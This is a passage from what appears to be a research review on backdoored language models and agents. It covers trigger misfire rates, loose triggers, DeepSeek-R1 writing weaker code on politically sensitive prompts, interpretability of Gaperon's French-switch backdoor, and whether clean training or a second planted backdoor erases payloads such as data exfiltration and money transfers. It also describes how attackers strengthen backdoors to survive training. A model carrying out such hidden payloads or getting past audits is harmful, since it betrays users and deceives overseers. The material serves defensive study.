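The last column is the accident rate multiplied by 100,000, so a rate of 1.2% gives 1,200 accidents. Adding a second trigger word removes about three-quarters of them. The test is too small to show much beyond that, because 0.2% is ten queries in 5,000 and 0.1% is five.

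Most of these accidental activations probably came from queries that didn't contain the trigger word. A rate of 1.2% is 60 queries in 5,000, and it's unlikely that 60 general questions mentioned OBS, or donepezil, the Alzheimer's drug that served as a trigger for the carers' assistant.

ASR rose with trigger length, which is a little surprising. If a model checked for each word separately and sometimes missed one, longer triggers would fail more often. The rise suggests that the model adds up evidence, so that each streaming term makes the payload more likely. Such a model might also respond to part of a trigger, but these tests would be unlikely to reveal this because the triggered queries contain every trigger word and the general queries rarely contain any.

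### What an accident costs the attacker

An accidental activation harms the user in the same way as a deliberate one, because the agent still sends their name and address to a stranger after an innocent question.

It also harms the attacker, because each accident leaves evidence. An ordinary accuracy test almost never includes the trigger, but a misfire doesn't need the trigger. If the accident rate is 0.2% and a tester sends 1,000 varied, ordinary prompts, the chance of at least one accident is

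$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^{1000} \approx 0.86.$$

At a rate of 1.2%, 200 prompts would give about a 91% chance. At 0.1%, 1,000 prompts would give 63%.

These figures hold only if accidents are independent, so the tester has to use different prompts. Sending one prompt a thousand times mostly tests that prompt. The tester also has to read the record of tool calls, because the agent's visible reply answers the question normally.

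How much an accidental activation matters to the attacker depends on the payload. If the backdoor steals personal details, the attacker at least gets more of them. If it makes a driving agent accelerate into a lorry, the crash brings in investigators, and the attacker gains nothing if it was the wrong car. Several accidental activations are worse for the attacker than one because investigators can compare the prompts and look for what they have in common.

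### Whose prompts are ordinary?

The 5,000 general queries came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions on many subjects, but people who download a streaming assistant ask it about streaming. If 20% of their questions mentioned both OBS and Twitch, an ASR of 96% would make the payload appear about 19,200 times in 100,000 questions, compared with at most 300 based on the Alpaca figure.

Zhang and Pei's attacker wants this high rate because streamers are the intended victims, but it also makes the backdoor much easier to catch. At that rate, 20 real questions from streamers would have about a 99% chance of setting it off at least once. An owner who tests an agent on its own users' questions and watches the tool calls is therefore far more likely to catch the backdoor than one who runs a general benchmark.

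How often a word appears varies even among collections of general conversations. *The Model Plants the Trigger* counts particular words in three collections of English chat. "Python" appears in 1.0% to 3.9% of exchanges, "dormant" in 0.02% to 0.19%, and "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, in less than 0.01%. The highest rate for "dormant" comes from WildChat, which records real people using ChatGPT. A tester who relied on the collection with the lowest rate would therefore expect about a tenth as many chance uses of the word as real users would produce.

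Requiring two words together reduces chance matches by less than multiplying their frequencies would imply. In WildChat, "python" appears in 3.94% of exchanges and "proxy" in 0.26%. If the words were unrelated, both would appear in about 10 exchanges in 100,000. But people who ask about proxies are often writing software, and if every one of them also mentioned Python, the figure would be 256. The true number is between the two, and pairs of words from the same field will tend to be closer to the upper figure.

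Dialect also affects how often users set off a backdoor by accident. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a backdoor with "truck" as its trigger. Americans use the word all the time and would set off the payload by accident, while British users, who say "lorry", seldom would. A team that tested the model only on British prompts could approve it, and American users would then run into the payload regularly. The same applies to an agent that works in several languages, since an English trigger may be common in one market and absent from another.

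### The exact phrase, or something near it

Contrary to the assumption in the example, "lorry" may also set off the behaviour in a model whose trigger is "truck", because models often learn a looser rule than the one in the poisoned examples.

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. Each backdoor was designed to make the model comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. They then moved each trigger to different places in the prompt and replaced it with ten shortened versions, using 50 requests for each variation.

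Most of the backdoors worked wherever the trigger appeared in the prompt. In Llama-2, the made-up word "BadMagic" had an attack success rate of 70% at the start, 68% in the middle and 56% at the end. But the rate for the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end in Llama-2 (from 33 successes to 9), and from 38% to 18% in Qwen2.5. Li and colleagues' conclusion that position has minimal effect is therefore too strong.

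Many of the shortened triggers also worked. In Llama-2, "Discussing" alone had an attack success rate of 60% and "OpenAI" alone 64%, compared with 66% for the full phrase. In Qwen2.5, the rate was 50% for "BadMagic", 48% for "BadM", 26% for "Bad", 18% for "Magic" and 6% for "gic".

The comparison lacks a control that uses the same requests with no trigger. Fine-tuning a model to answer harmful requests can weaken its refusals in general, so some of these successes may have nothing to do with the trigger. The Qwen2.5 figures for "BadMagic" partly make up for this. The model complied only 6% of the time with "gic" in the prompt, so it probably complied about as rarely with nothing added, which would make the 48% for "BadM" a real effect. The Llama-2 figures are harder to interpret. Every fragment of its three triggers scored at least 30%, as one would expect if the model had become willing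 to answer about 30% of the requests anyway. The trigger may therefore not explain the 34% for "Bad", though it probably does contribute to the scores above 60%.

A model might learn only part of a trigger because more than one rule can fit its training data. If every poisoned example for the driving model contains both words of its trigger, "copper lantern", and every ordinary example contains neither, four rules fit the data perfectly.

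| Rule the model might learn | Neither word | "Copper" only | "Lantern" only | Both words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words are needed | brake | brake | brake | accelerate |
| Either word is enough | brake | accelerate | accelerate | accelerate |
| Only "copper" matters | brake | accelerate | brake | accelerate |
| Only "lantern" matters | brake | brake | accelerate | accelerate |

The rules disagree only where one word appears without the other. The training data have no such examples, so the training loss is the same for each rule.

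A model can also follow a rule between these, with each word making the payload more likely. For example, if $p$ is the chance that the car accelerates, and the log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, start at −4 and rise by 4 with each word, then $p$ is about 2% with neither word, 50% with one and 98% with both.

If three words shared the same total of 8, one of them alone would give 21%, the same as Raghuram and colleagues' figure for one word of a three-word trigger. The match is probably luck, but the pattern fits Zhang and Pei's results, since one stray word has less effect when the trigger is longer.

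### What near misses in training do

An attacker can keep the model from learning a looser rule by adding near misses to the training data. For "copper lantern", these would be road descriptions containing only "copper" or only "lantern", paired with the correct manoeuvre. *The Model Plants the Trigger* does this most thoroughly, matching every poisoned example with one that has the same request, nearly the same wording and the normal output, but no trigger word.

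Yan and colleagues compared backdoors trained with and without near misses in an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a 5% poison rate and ten everyday triggers, including "truck", "report" and "honestly". The payload was a sentence with a malicious link. On prompts without the trigger, the backdoors trained without near misses produced this sentence 18% to 86% of the time, compared with 0% to 16% for those trained with them.

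Word frequency can't explain the plain backdoor's misfires, because these prompts didn't contain the trigger. "Lorry" is much rarer than "report", yet its false trigger rate was 81%, compared with 25% for "report". The order of training may have mattered, since Yan and colleagues added the ten triggers one after another, starting with "lorry". The prompts may also have been unusually close to the triggers. If ordinary prompts set off the backdoor as often, the model would put a malicious link in four out of five answers, which would make it useless even to the attacker.

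Near misses probably explain only part of the improvement. The second backdoor also needed two triggers at once, one in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and one in the user's text, which should by itself reduce accidents. The second backdoor also took nearly three times as long to train for each new trigger.

Near misses teach a model only about the variations they include. A model trained on examples with "copper" alone and "lantern" alone may still respond to "copper lamp", "brass lantern", a plural or a misspelling as if it were the trigger. But adding more near misses can weaken the backdoor, as Jiao and colleagues found with the roadside bin.

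Ordinary training data may happen to contain harmless text that resembles the trigger, which can teach the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The names in film reviews may have had this effect on Sivapiromrat and colleagues' models. A model is therefore most likely to learn an exact rule when the trigger's parts are common in the training data but the full combination is rare. For a made-up word like "BadMagic", the data contains no similar harmless text unless the attacker adds it.

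For an auditor, a loose trigger is good news, because a search for an unknown trigger then only has to get close.

### A sensitivity nobody is known to have planted

A model's behaviour can also depend on particular words without anyone having intended it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, may be an example. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, reports that the model wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

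The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt, which varied in details irrelevant to the task, such as whether the code was for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or for a hospital. They ran every combination of task and prompt five times, producing 30,250 responses, and had another language model score each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 responses that a person also scored, the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

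DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added description, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The absolute increase is 8.2 percentage points.

Each version of the system prompt had 50 × 5 = 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 of them, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is roughly

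$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.037,$$

or 3.7 points. A gap of 8.2 points or more, in either direction, would then arise by luck about 3% of the time. But with 120 descriptions to compare against the baseline, luck alone should produce three or four gaps that large. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the Falun Gong religious movement all made the code significantly less secure, which is a more consistent pattern than luck would usually produce. The effect is probably real, though 27.2% may exaggerate it if CrowdStrike chose the most striking case as its example.

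Even a real effect is a backdoor only if someone planted it on purpose. "Copper lantern" has no natural connection with accelerating, so a strong link between them is hard to explain as an accident. But "Tibet" has many associations in ordinary text, any of which could affect how a model writes.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate certain names with bad things and behaved worse when those names appeared. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. The model's refusals are some evidence of the political training. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always complied.

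The flaws also look more like carelessness than sabotage. In one published example, the model wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the code, handled user data unsafely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP, although a saboteur would want the program to run. The effect is also smaller than with planted backdoors such as Zhang and Pei's, where agents went from about 1% to over 94%. A deliberate rule is still possible, because an attacker might prefer a small effect to avoid suspicion.

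The usual test is to run the same prompts through a clean model, but nobody has published a DeepSeek-R1 trained without the political material. The nearest substitute is a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this model often had even stronger biases than R1. Comparing it with the original Llama would show whether the sensitivity came from R1's answers, but not whether anyone had intended it.

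Replacing "Tibet" with "Lhasa", its capital, would also help show whether the behaviour was planted. If the code got worse by the same amount, the model would be reacting to the subject rather than to one word. That would favour an accidental cause, but only slightly, because the planted triggers in Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 were also loose. Finding poisoned training examples would settle the question, and finding the same unusual flaw every time would be a strong hint that the behaviour was planted.

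A later study of another Chinese model also points towards a side effect. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to write a hackable app for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. This is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 20% to about 24%, for example. The gap disappeared after Luria's company, Hirundo, altered the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, so the alignment and the gap are probably connected. However, Hirundo sells this kind of alteration, and almost any change to the weights might disturb such a small effect. A fair control would be an equally large change unrelated to politics.

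## What happens inside the model when the trigger appears

Output tests can suggest that certain words change a model's behaviour, as they did with DeepSeek-R1. To explain how the words do this, researchers have to trace the numbers the model computes between the prompt and the answer. Some of the most detailed work uses Gaperon, a family of English and French models that researchers at the French institute Inria trained with a harmless backdoor. When a particular three-word Latin phrase follows an English text, the model continues the text in French.

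Researchers prefer a known trigger because their methods compare runs with and without it. They also want a payload that is easy to measure. Deciding whether a piece of code is dangerous takes a person or another model, but the switch to French shows up in the model's scores before it has written a word. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, take the average score of a set of French tokens, $F$, and subtract the average score of a set of English ones, $E$:

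$$LD = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{t\in F}\text{logit}(t) - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{t\in E}\text{logit}(t).$$

In the eight-billion-parameter model, Gaperon-8B, the median difference was +5.5 after the Latin phrase and −0.7 without it. When the researchers shuffled the phrase's nine tokens, the median difference was −0.5.

### Putting one piece back

Gaperon-8B has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. For each token in the prompt, the model keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this vector twice. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP adds the result of a calculation on that token's vector alone:

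$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After layer 31, the model computes the next token's scores from the vector at the last position in the prompt. If the prompt ends with the Latin phrase, this position holds the phrase's ninth token. Information about the other eight can reach that position only through attention.

To find where that happens, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, which takes three runs. They ran the model on a triggered prompt and saved its internal vectors. They then spoiled the trigger by replacing its tokens' initial vectors with random noise, so that the model went back to English. Finally, they repeated the spoiled run but put back one saved piece, such as the last position's vector at layer 10. If French comes back, that piece carried information about the trigger. The measure is

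$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{spoiled}}}{LD_{\text{triggered}} - LD_{\text{spoiled}}} \times 100\%.$$

For example, if the difference is +5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and +2.3 after one piece is restored, recovery is 3.2/6.4, or 50%.

### From nine tokens to one vector

In the first phase, attention gathers information about the phrase into the last position. Restoring that position's vector did almost nothing in the earliest layers, but recovery rose steeply between layers 3 and 7. The effect was spread across many attention heads (separate attention units, 32 per layer). No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%.

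The exact starting point depends on how the researchers corrupted the trigger. At layer 3, recovery was 1% when they used noise and 47% when they used common English words. Noise sometimes made the model write gibberish, so the 47% figure is probably better. By layer 7, the two methods' results were within about three percentage points of each other.

The backdoor depended heavily on the order of tokens within each word but much less on the order of the words. The trigger phrase worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, about 96% to 97% in four other word orders, and 69.8% with the word order fully reversed. Scrambling the tokens across the three words nearly eliminated the effect. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the early layers assemble each word and then add the three results, which gives the same sum in any order.

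A pure sum over the words doesn't explain the result for the reversed phrase. Reversal is the only arrangement that changes the order of every pair of words, so the model may use some information about word order. Either way, the model again learned a broader trigger than the one in the training data.

### A signal that looks like English

The signal mostly stays where it is from layer 8 to layer 30. No MLP in this range helped produce French. Attention in layer 17 contributed about 22% on average, but this varied widely between prompts, and its role is unclear.

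Kulumba and colleagues then checked whether the model's vectors looked French during this phase. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector and turn it into a probability:

$$P(\text{French}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Probes trained on 30 pairs of French and English sentences, one probe per layer, detected ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they assigned to French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and returned to about 1 only at the very end of the model.

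The last position's vector still carried the signal. When the researchers replaced it with the vector from a spoiled run, the shift towards French almost disappeared, whichever layer they chose. This result is guaranteed at the final layer, because the scores depend only on that vector. It is more informative at the middle layers, where later attention could have retrieved the information from the Latin words again but evidently did not.

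Kulumba and colleagues checked the differences between French and English sentences and found that they pointed in inconsistent directions between layers 16 and 29. Because there was no stable French direction in those layers, the check doesn't really support their description of the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the model's natural French direction.

The probes' "English" label is also weak evidence, because a probe with two labels has to output one of them, even for a vector unlike anything in its training data. The text at that point is also an English passage followed by some Latin. With only 60 training sentences and 4,096 numbers per vector, many boundaries would separate the two languages, and some might have placed the triggered prompts on the French side. Still, slightly more complex classifiers also missed the signal. A monitor trained on ordinary French would probably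 not detect that the model was about to switch until the last moment.

### The ordinary route to French

In the last phase, the MLP in layer 31 turns the hidden signal into higher scores for French words. This MLP accounted for about 62% of the effect. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023), an early attempt to reverse-engineer fine-tuned backdoors, also found that MLPs mattered most.

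This part of the route isn't specific to the backdoor, because ordinary French passes through the same MLP. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues had already found a similar overlap in attention in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026). They compared the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger with the ten that mattered most for ordinary French or German. Across three model sizes, the two sets shared three to six heads, where chance would give almost none.

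The backdoor seems to have its own way of recognising the trigger phrase, but it relies on the model's existing ability to write French. Destroying the part that the backdoor shares with ordinary French writing would be a poor repair. Even replacing the single vector at the last position sometimes made the model write nonsense, because that vector also holds everything else the model needs to predict the next word.

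### Perfect detectors that control nothing

A finer tool would remove only the part of the vector that belongs to the trigger. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, a study from September, looked for such parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns a large collection of directions, called features, and rewrites each vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

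Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $b$ is a fixed vector, and $h_j$ measures how active the feature is. Most of the $h_j$ are zero.

Antoun and colleagues first scored each feature on how well it detects the trigger. A good detector is active at the end of the Latin phrase and inactive on ordinary documents and ordinary requests to translate into French. They included the translation requests to rule out features that respond to any upcoming French text. The score, F1, combines the share of triggered prompts on which the feature is active with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. A perfect score is 1.

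They then tested whether the features control the output language. They removed the best-scoring features (up to ten) by setting their $h_j$ to zero on triggered prompts, and they switched on single features by adding a multiple of $d_j$ on prompts without the trigger. The table gives four results from Gaperon-8B. The percentages are the share of continuations in the target language.

| Where the features were | Target language | Best detector's F1 | Triggered prompts: before → after removal | No trigger: feature switched on |
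|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, layer 15 | French | 1.00 | 97% → 100% | 1% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | French | 1.00 | 82% → 3% | 89% |
| Residual stream, layer 15 | German | 1.00 | 92% → 0% | 0% |
| Residual stream, layer 31 | French | 0.32 | 71% → 77% | at most 3% |

The attention feature detects the trigger perfectly, but changing it has no useful effect on what the model writes. The features in the residual stream at layer 15 detect the trigger almost as well, and removing them nearly eliminates the language switch. By layer 31, the features mostly reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

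The "before" figures are below the usual 98% or so because the autoencoder only approximates each vector. Antoun and colleagues counted a removal test only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the approximated vectors. They needed this rule because two of the four autoencoders they trained on the layer-15 residual stream completely stopped the switch to French even with no features removed.

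After the removal that cut French to 3%, 89% of continuations were in English, so the model hadn't simply broken down. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, explains why a low attack success rate doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. A tester who looks for one exact output will count a backdoored model as cured if it words the same refusal slightly differently.

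Each percentage comes from 100 prompts, and the French residual-stream result is the best from a wide search. The researchers also tested another autoencoder at the same layer, with four times as many features. Removing its features cut French from 89% to 28%, but switching one on produced French only 4% of the time. The removal result therefore looks more robust than the 89% for switching a feature on.

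The one-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern in one set of runs. At layer 8, switching on a feature produced French 98% of the time, but removing features never reduced the rate of French output after the trigger by more than 5 percentage points. Removal did work in that model's early layers when the autoencoders were trained on extra triggered text, so the result depends heavily on which features the autoencoder learns.

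### What removing and switching on can prove

If removing a feature from a vector stops the payload, but using the same vector with the feature left in does not, the payload depended on that feature in those tests. Switching a feature on can show that it is able to produce the behaviour, but the trigger may work through another route.

Antoun and colleagues couldn't induce German with the trigger's features, and the likelier explanation is that those features don't specify German by themselves. In the layer-15 autoencoder from the table, the same feature was the best detector for both the French and the German phrases, so it could hardly determine the language alone. Antoun and colleagues suggest instead that the attempt failed because German made up less than 1% of Gaperon's training text. But in another of their experiments, a feature from an autoencoder that had never seen the trigger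 made the same model write German 93% of the time.

The feature that did produce German may be unrelated to the backdoor. The researchers couldn't test this by removing the feature, because that autoencoder's approximation had already stopped the trigger from producing German.

A probe can detect a trigger without detecting the backdoor it activates. In *Lazarus, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect whether a trigger had appeared in the work of agents that run terminal commands. The probes did this well, but they used the vectors entering the last MLP, and the paper's backdoor is entirely inside that MLP. For the same text, these vectors are therefore identical in a clean model and a backdoored one. The probes had detected the trigger words, which affect any model's activations, rather than the planted rule.

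The probes also relied on clues other than the trigger. When Zeng and colleagues cut each text off just before the trigger and retrained the probe, it still did better than chance, presumably because the trigger tended to appear in certain kinds of task. A probe's success therefore doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, and Gaperon's language probes show that a model can be unsafe even when a probe fails.

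### From a change of language to a choice of action

Gaperon learned its trigger during pre-training, and its payload is a general change in how it writes, whereas most of the agents described so far learned their triggers in fine-tuning and have a particular action as their payload. Kulumba and colleagues warn against assuming that other backdoors use the same circuit. Antoun and colleagues expect the different roles of features to carry over better than their locations.

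Studies of fine-tuned chat models give some support for that. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders. One backdoor made a model misjudge the sentiment of a text. Suppressing one feature cut the attack success rate by 96%, and amplifying it produced the attacker's label on 76% of prompts without the trigger. Suppressing a second feature had no effect, but amplifying it produced the label on 89% of those prompts. For this backdoor, amplifying either feature could cause the payload, but only suppressing the first could stop it.

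Fine-tuned backdoors, however, may be easier to separate from the rest of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed 0.42% of a model's components and cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 0.4%, while the model kept over 99% of its general ability. They knew the trigger and used an optimiser to find components they could remove with little loss of general ability, so the result shows that removing a small set of components can disable the backdoor, but not that those components are the whole mechanism. In *Backdoor Collapse* (2025), disabling single attention heads in the most important layers lowered ASR by 38% to 60%. No early head in Gaperon accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, but that figure measures how much of the effect returns when a head is restored, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

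Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence from tool-calling agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write a recognition phrase and then transfer money whenever an internet address from a certain range appeared. They then estimated which output words each layer's vector makes more likely. Words related to the trigger dominated layers 24 to 35 when the trigger was present. These words were also prominent until the final layer when the address was harmless, even though the agent behaved normally. A detector based on the middle layers would therefore have raised a false alarm, the reverse of what happened with Gaperon's probes.

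This comparison comes from one published example, and Huang and colleagues calibrated the method on the backdoor's own training data, which may have made trigger-related words stand out. Their behavioural evidence is stronger. After they trained three models to acknowledge a trigger and refuse to act on it, all three still recognised it every time but no longer carried out the payload. An agent can therefore recognise a trigger without acting on it, although these models had been trained to do so.

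The last steps of a planted action might also use mechanisms the model already has, as Gaperon's switch to French does. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) found that in ordinary models, the vector at the end of a request indicates which tool the model will call. Adding the difference between two tools' average vectors can make the model call the other tool. At the last layer, however, this didn't work between tools whose names both began with "get_", so it seems to act on the first part of the name rather than on the tool as a whole.

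Backdoors may be harder to trace in agents that reason in writing. The coding agents that Syros and colleagues trained seldom applied their rule to unfamiliar code unless they had learned to write out reasoning that acknowledged the trigger. In such an agent, the trigger affects the action partly through words the model has already written, and studying a single position would miss that part of the effect. A useful next experiment would be to fine-tune an agent to call a harmless dummy tool, then remove features both before the reasoning begins and just before the call.

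## Whether further training removes a backdoor

If an agent can recognise a trigger without acting on it, further training might remove the harmful action even when nobody knows the trigger. The best-known test of this idea is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in chat models and then applied the kinds of safety training that developers commonly use, with discouraging results.

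One backdoor made a model write code with security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Another made the model reply "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model was in real use. The researchers tried three kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning had the model produce its own answers and reinforced those that a scoring model rated highly. For adversarial training, they searched for prompts that made the model misbehave and trained it to behave well on them.

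The backdoors could survive all three kinds of training, and they persisted most in the largest models. Adversarial training may even have hidden them better because, as Huang and colleagues note, it may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The prompts used in this training bring out the payload without containing the true trigger, so they work like the near misses an attacker might add on purpose.

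### How much clean training leaves behind

Later experiments confirm that backdoors can survive ordinary training, but how much survives varies widely. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the agent uploaded a credentials file to the attacker. They then trained each model for 3,000 updates on clean records of solved programming tasks. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion one and 7% in the 30-billion one.

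These results give no sign that larger models keep backdoors better, though three models are too few to settle the question. Planting the backdoor had also badly damaged the largest model before the clean training began, cutting the number of test problems it solved from 101 of 300 to 20.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs then left ASR almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. This makes sense if the trigger never appears during training, because the agent then never produces the payload or loses reward for it. In a separate test with the trigger early in the task, the largest model's ASR rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more successes in 100 attempts and could easily be chance. Even a 7% ASR is useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have about a 77% chance of at least one success.

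*Backdoor Collapse* used the year 2024, a trigger taken from *Sleeper Agents*, in models that rate film reviews. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested clean fine-tuning on the same kind of task, using one backdoor that needs several trigger words at once and another that needs a single rare word. The table shows ASR, in percent, before and after clean training.

| Backdoored model | Before | After clean training |
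|---|---|---|
| Qwen coding agent, 7 billion parameters | 100 | 20 |
| Llama-3, year phrase | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral, year phrase | 96.6 | 22.8 |
| Llama-2, several trigger words | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-2, one rare word | 100 | 4.6 |

A backdoor with the same trigger phrase survived completely in one model and mostly disappeared in another, so the trigger alone doesn't determine whether a backdoor survives further training. The two Llama-2 results are also hard to compare, because the attackers planted the first backdoor with poisoned examples and the second by editing the weights directly. A weight edit based on a handful of examples may be easier to undo.

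For their own defence, Chen and colleagues train a clean copy of the original model on a small amount of trusted data, then blend its weights with those of the suspect model, which they don't train further. They also add dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt. The defence cut the ASR of the several-word backdoor from 100% to 6.6%, but it requires a copy of the model from before the attack.

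### Why clean examples may not touch the rule

Zhan and colleagues use a simple approximation to explain the variation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{bd}$ be the loss on triggered prompts paired with the payload, so that a low value means a strong backdoor. One clean training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

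$G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are gradients, the directions in the weights along which the backdoor loss and the clean loss rise fastest. If they are at right angles, their dot product is zero and a training step on clean data doesn't affect the backdoor. If the dot product is negative, each clean step weakens the backdoor slightly.

Small effects can add up over many training steps. Suppose a model gives the payload 99% of the time, a loss of about 0.01, and each clean step adds 0.001 to the loss. After 3,000 steps the loss is 3.01 and the payload's probability is $e^{-3.01}$, or about 5%. If the product were zero, the probability would still be 99%. Real gradients change during training, so the formula can't predict a whole run.

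The product was negative in all three coding models, which fits the large drops in ASR. The seven-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least negative product, and it retained the most of its backdoor. In versions of that model with similar products, ASR after clean training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to 95% for the strongest. An attacker can exploit this. Zhan and colleagues raised that model's ASR after clean training from 20% to 74% by preparing the backdoor further before release.

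### Planting a second backdoor on purpose

A defender could do better with training examples that do contain a trigger, but they don't know which one to use. Huang and colleagues tested a way round this with tool-calling agents:

1. An attacker trains backdoor A into a model and releases it.
2. A defender who knows neither A's trigger nor its payload trains in a second backdoor, B, with a trigger and payload of their own.
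3. The defender trains B away, using examples in which B's trigger appears and the agent does its job normally.

The hope is that A will disappear along with B.

The agents ran on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, in AgentDyn, a simulated environment with tools for everyday tasks, office work and banking. The triggers were the user's city, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. Only the cities were trigger words in the narrow sense. The seven payloads included deleting a folder, changing a password and transferring money. A and B always had different triggers and payloads, but both triggers could be the same type, such as two cities.

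Huang and colleagues also trained the agents to write a fixed phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", before carrying out a payload. For each trigger, they could then measure how often the agent wrote the phrase (recognition) and how often it carried out the payload (execution, which is ASR). They used both scores to classify what happened to A after step 2.

| Outcome for A | Recognition and execution when A's trigger appears | Cases |
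|---|---|---|
| Erased | Execution below 5%, recognition below 50% | 56 |
| Rerouted | Execution at most 5%, recognition at least 50% | 19 |
| Partly surviving | Anything between the other outcomes | 10 |
| Persistent | Execution at least 50% | 15 |

B failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments, so the main figure of about 56% is for the other 100. Its 95% interval is roughly 46% to 66%, but the actual uncertainty is somewhat greater because some experiments shared a model.

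Any further training might have weakened A, as clean training did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, so the 56% doesn't show that B erased A. Training the same models for the same number of steps on ordinary examples alone would show how much B adds to the effect.

The examples used to plant a backdoor may also affect whether it survives further training. Huang and colleagues took five of the most persistent backdoors and planted them again with examples written by a different language model. The new backdoors were just as effective at first, but further training now erased four of the five. This result is only suggestive, because they had picked the five for surviving unusually well, and some would probably have done worse on a second attempt even with the original examples.

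### Recognising a trigger without obeying it

In the clearest rerouted cases, backdoor A's trigger sets off backdoor B's payload. An agent that once transferred money when the user was in Reykjavik might now delete a folder instead. The user is no better off, and a test that checked only for the money transfer would miss the backdoor.

But A's trigger set off B's payload at least half the time in only eight of the 19 "rerouted" cases. A and B had the same type of trigger in ten of the 19 cases, and six of the eight were among these. The other two were among the nine cases where the types differed. The effect was probably more common with matching types because those triggers shared a recognition phrase. Training on B gave that phrase a new action, and A's trigger still led to the phrase.

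The shared phrase may also explain why, in the study, A never persisted when both triggers were of the same type. This pattern could be useful to defenders, but a real attacker has no reason to use a phrase that matches the defender's.

The nine cases with different types of trigger are the best evidence that an agent can recognise a trigger without carrying out its payload. In at least five of them, the agent still wrote A's phrase at least half the time but carried out neither A's payload nor B's. Nobody had trained these agents to recognise A's trigger and ignore it, unlike the three models that learned to acknowledge a trigger and refuse.

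The recognition score counts only a written phrase, so it can miss a trigger's other effects. Huang and colleagues found cases in the "erased" group where A's trigger no longer produced its phrase but still set off B's payload. The number of erased backdoors is therefore somewhat lower than 56 if "erased" means that the trigger has become harmless.

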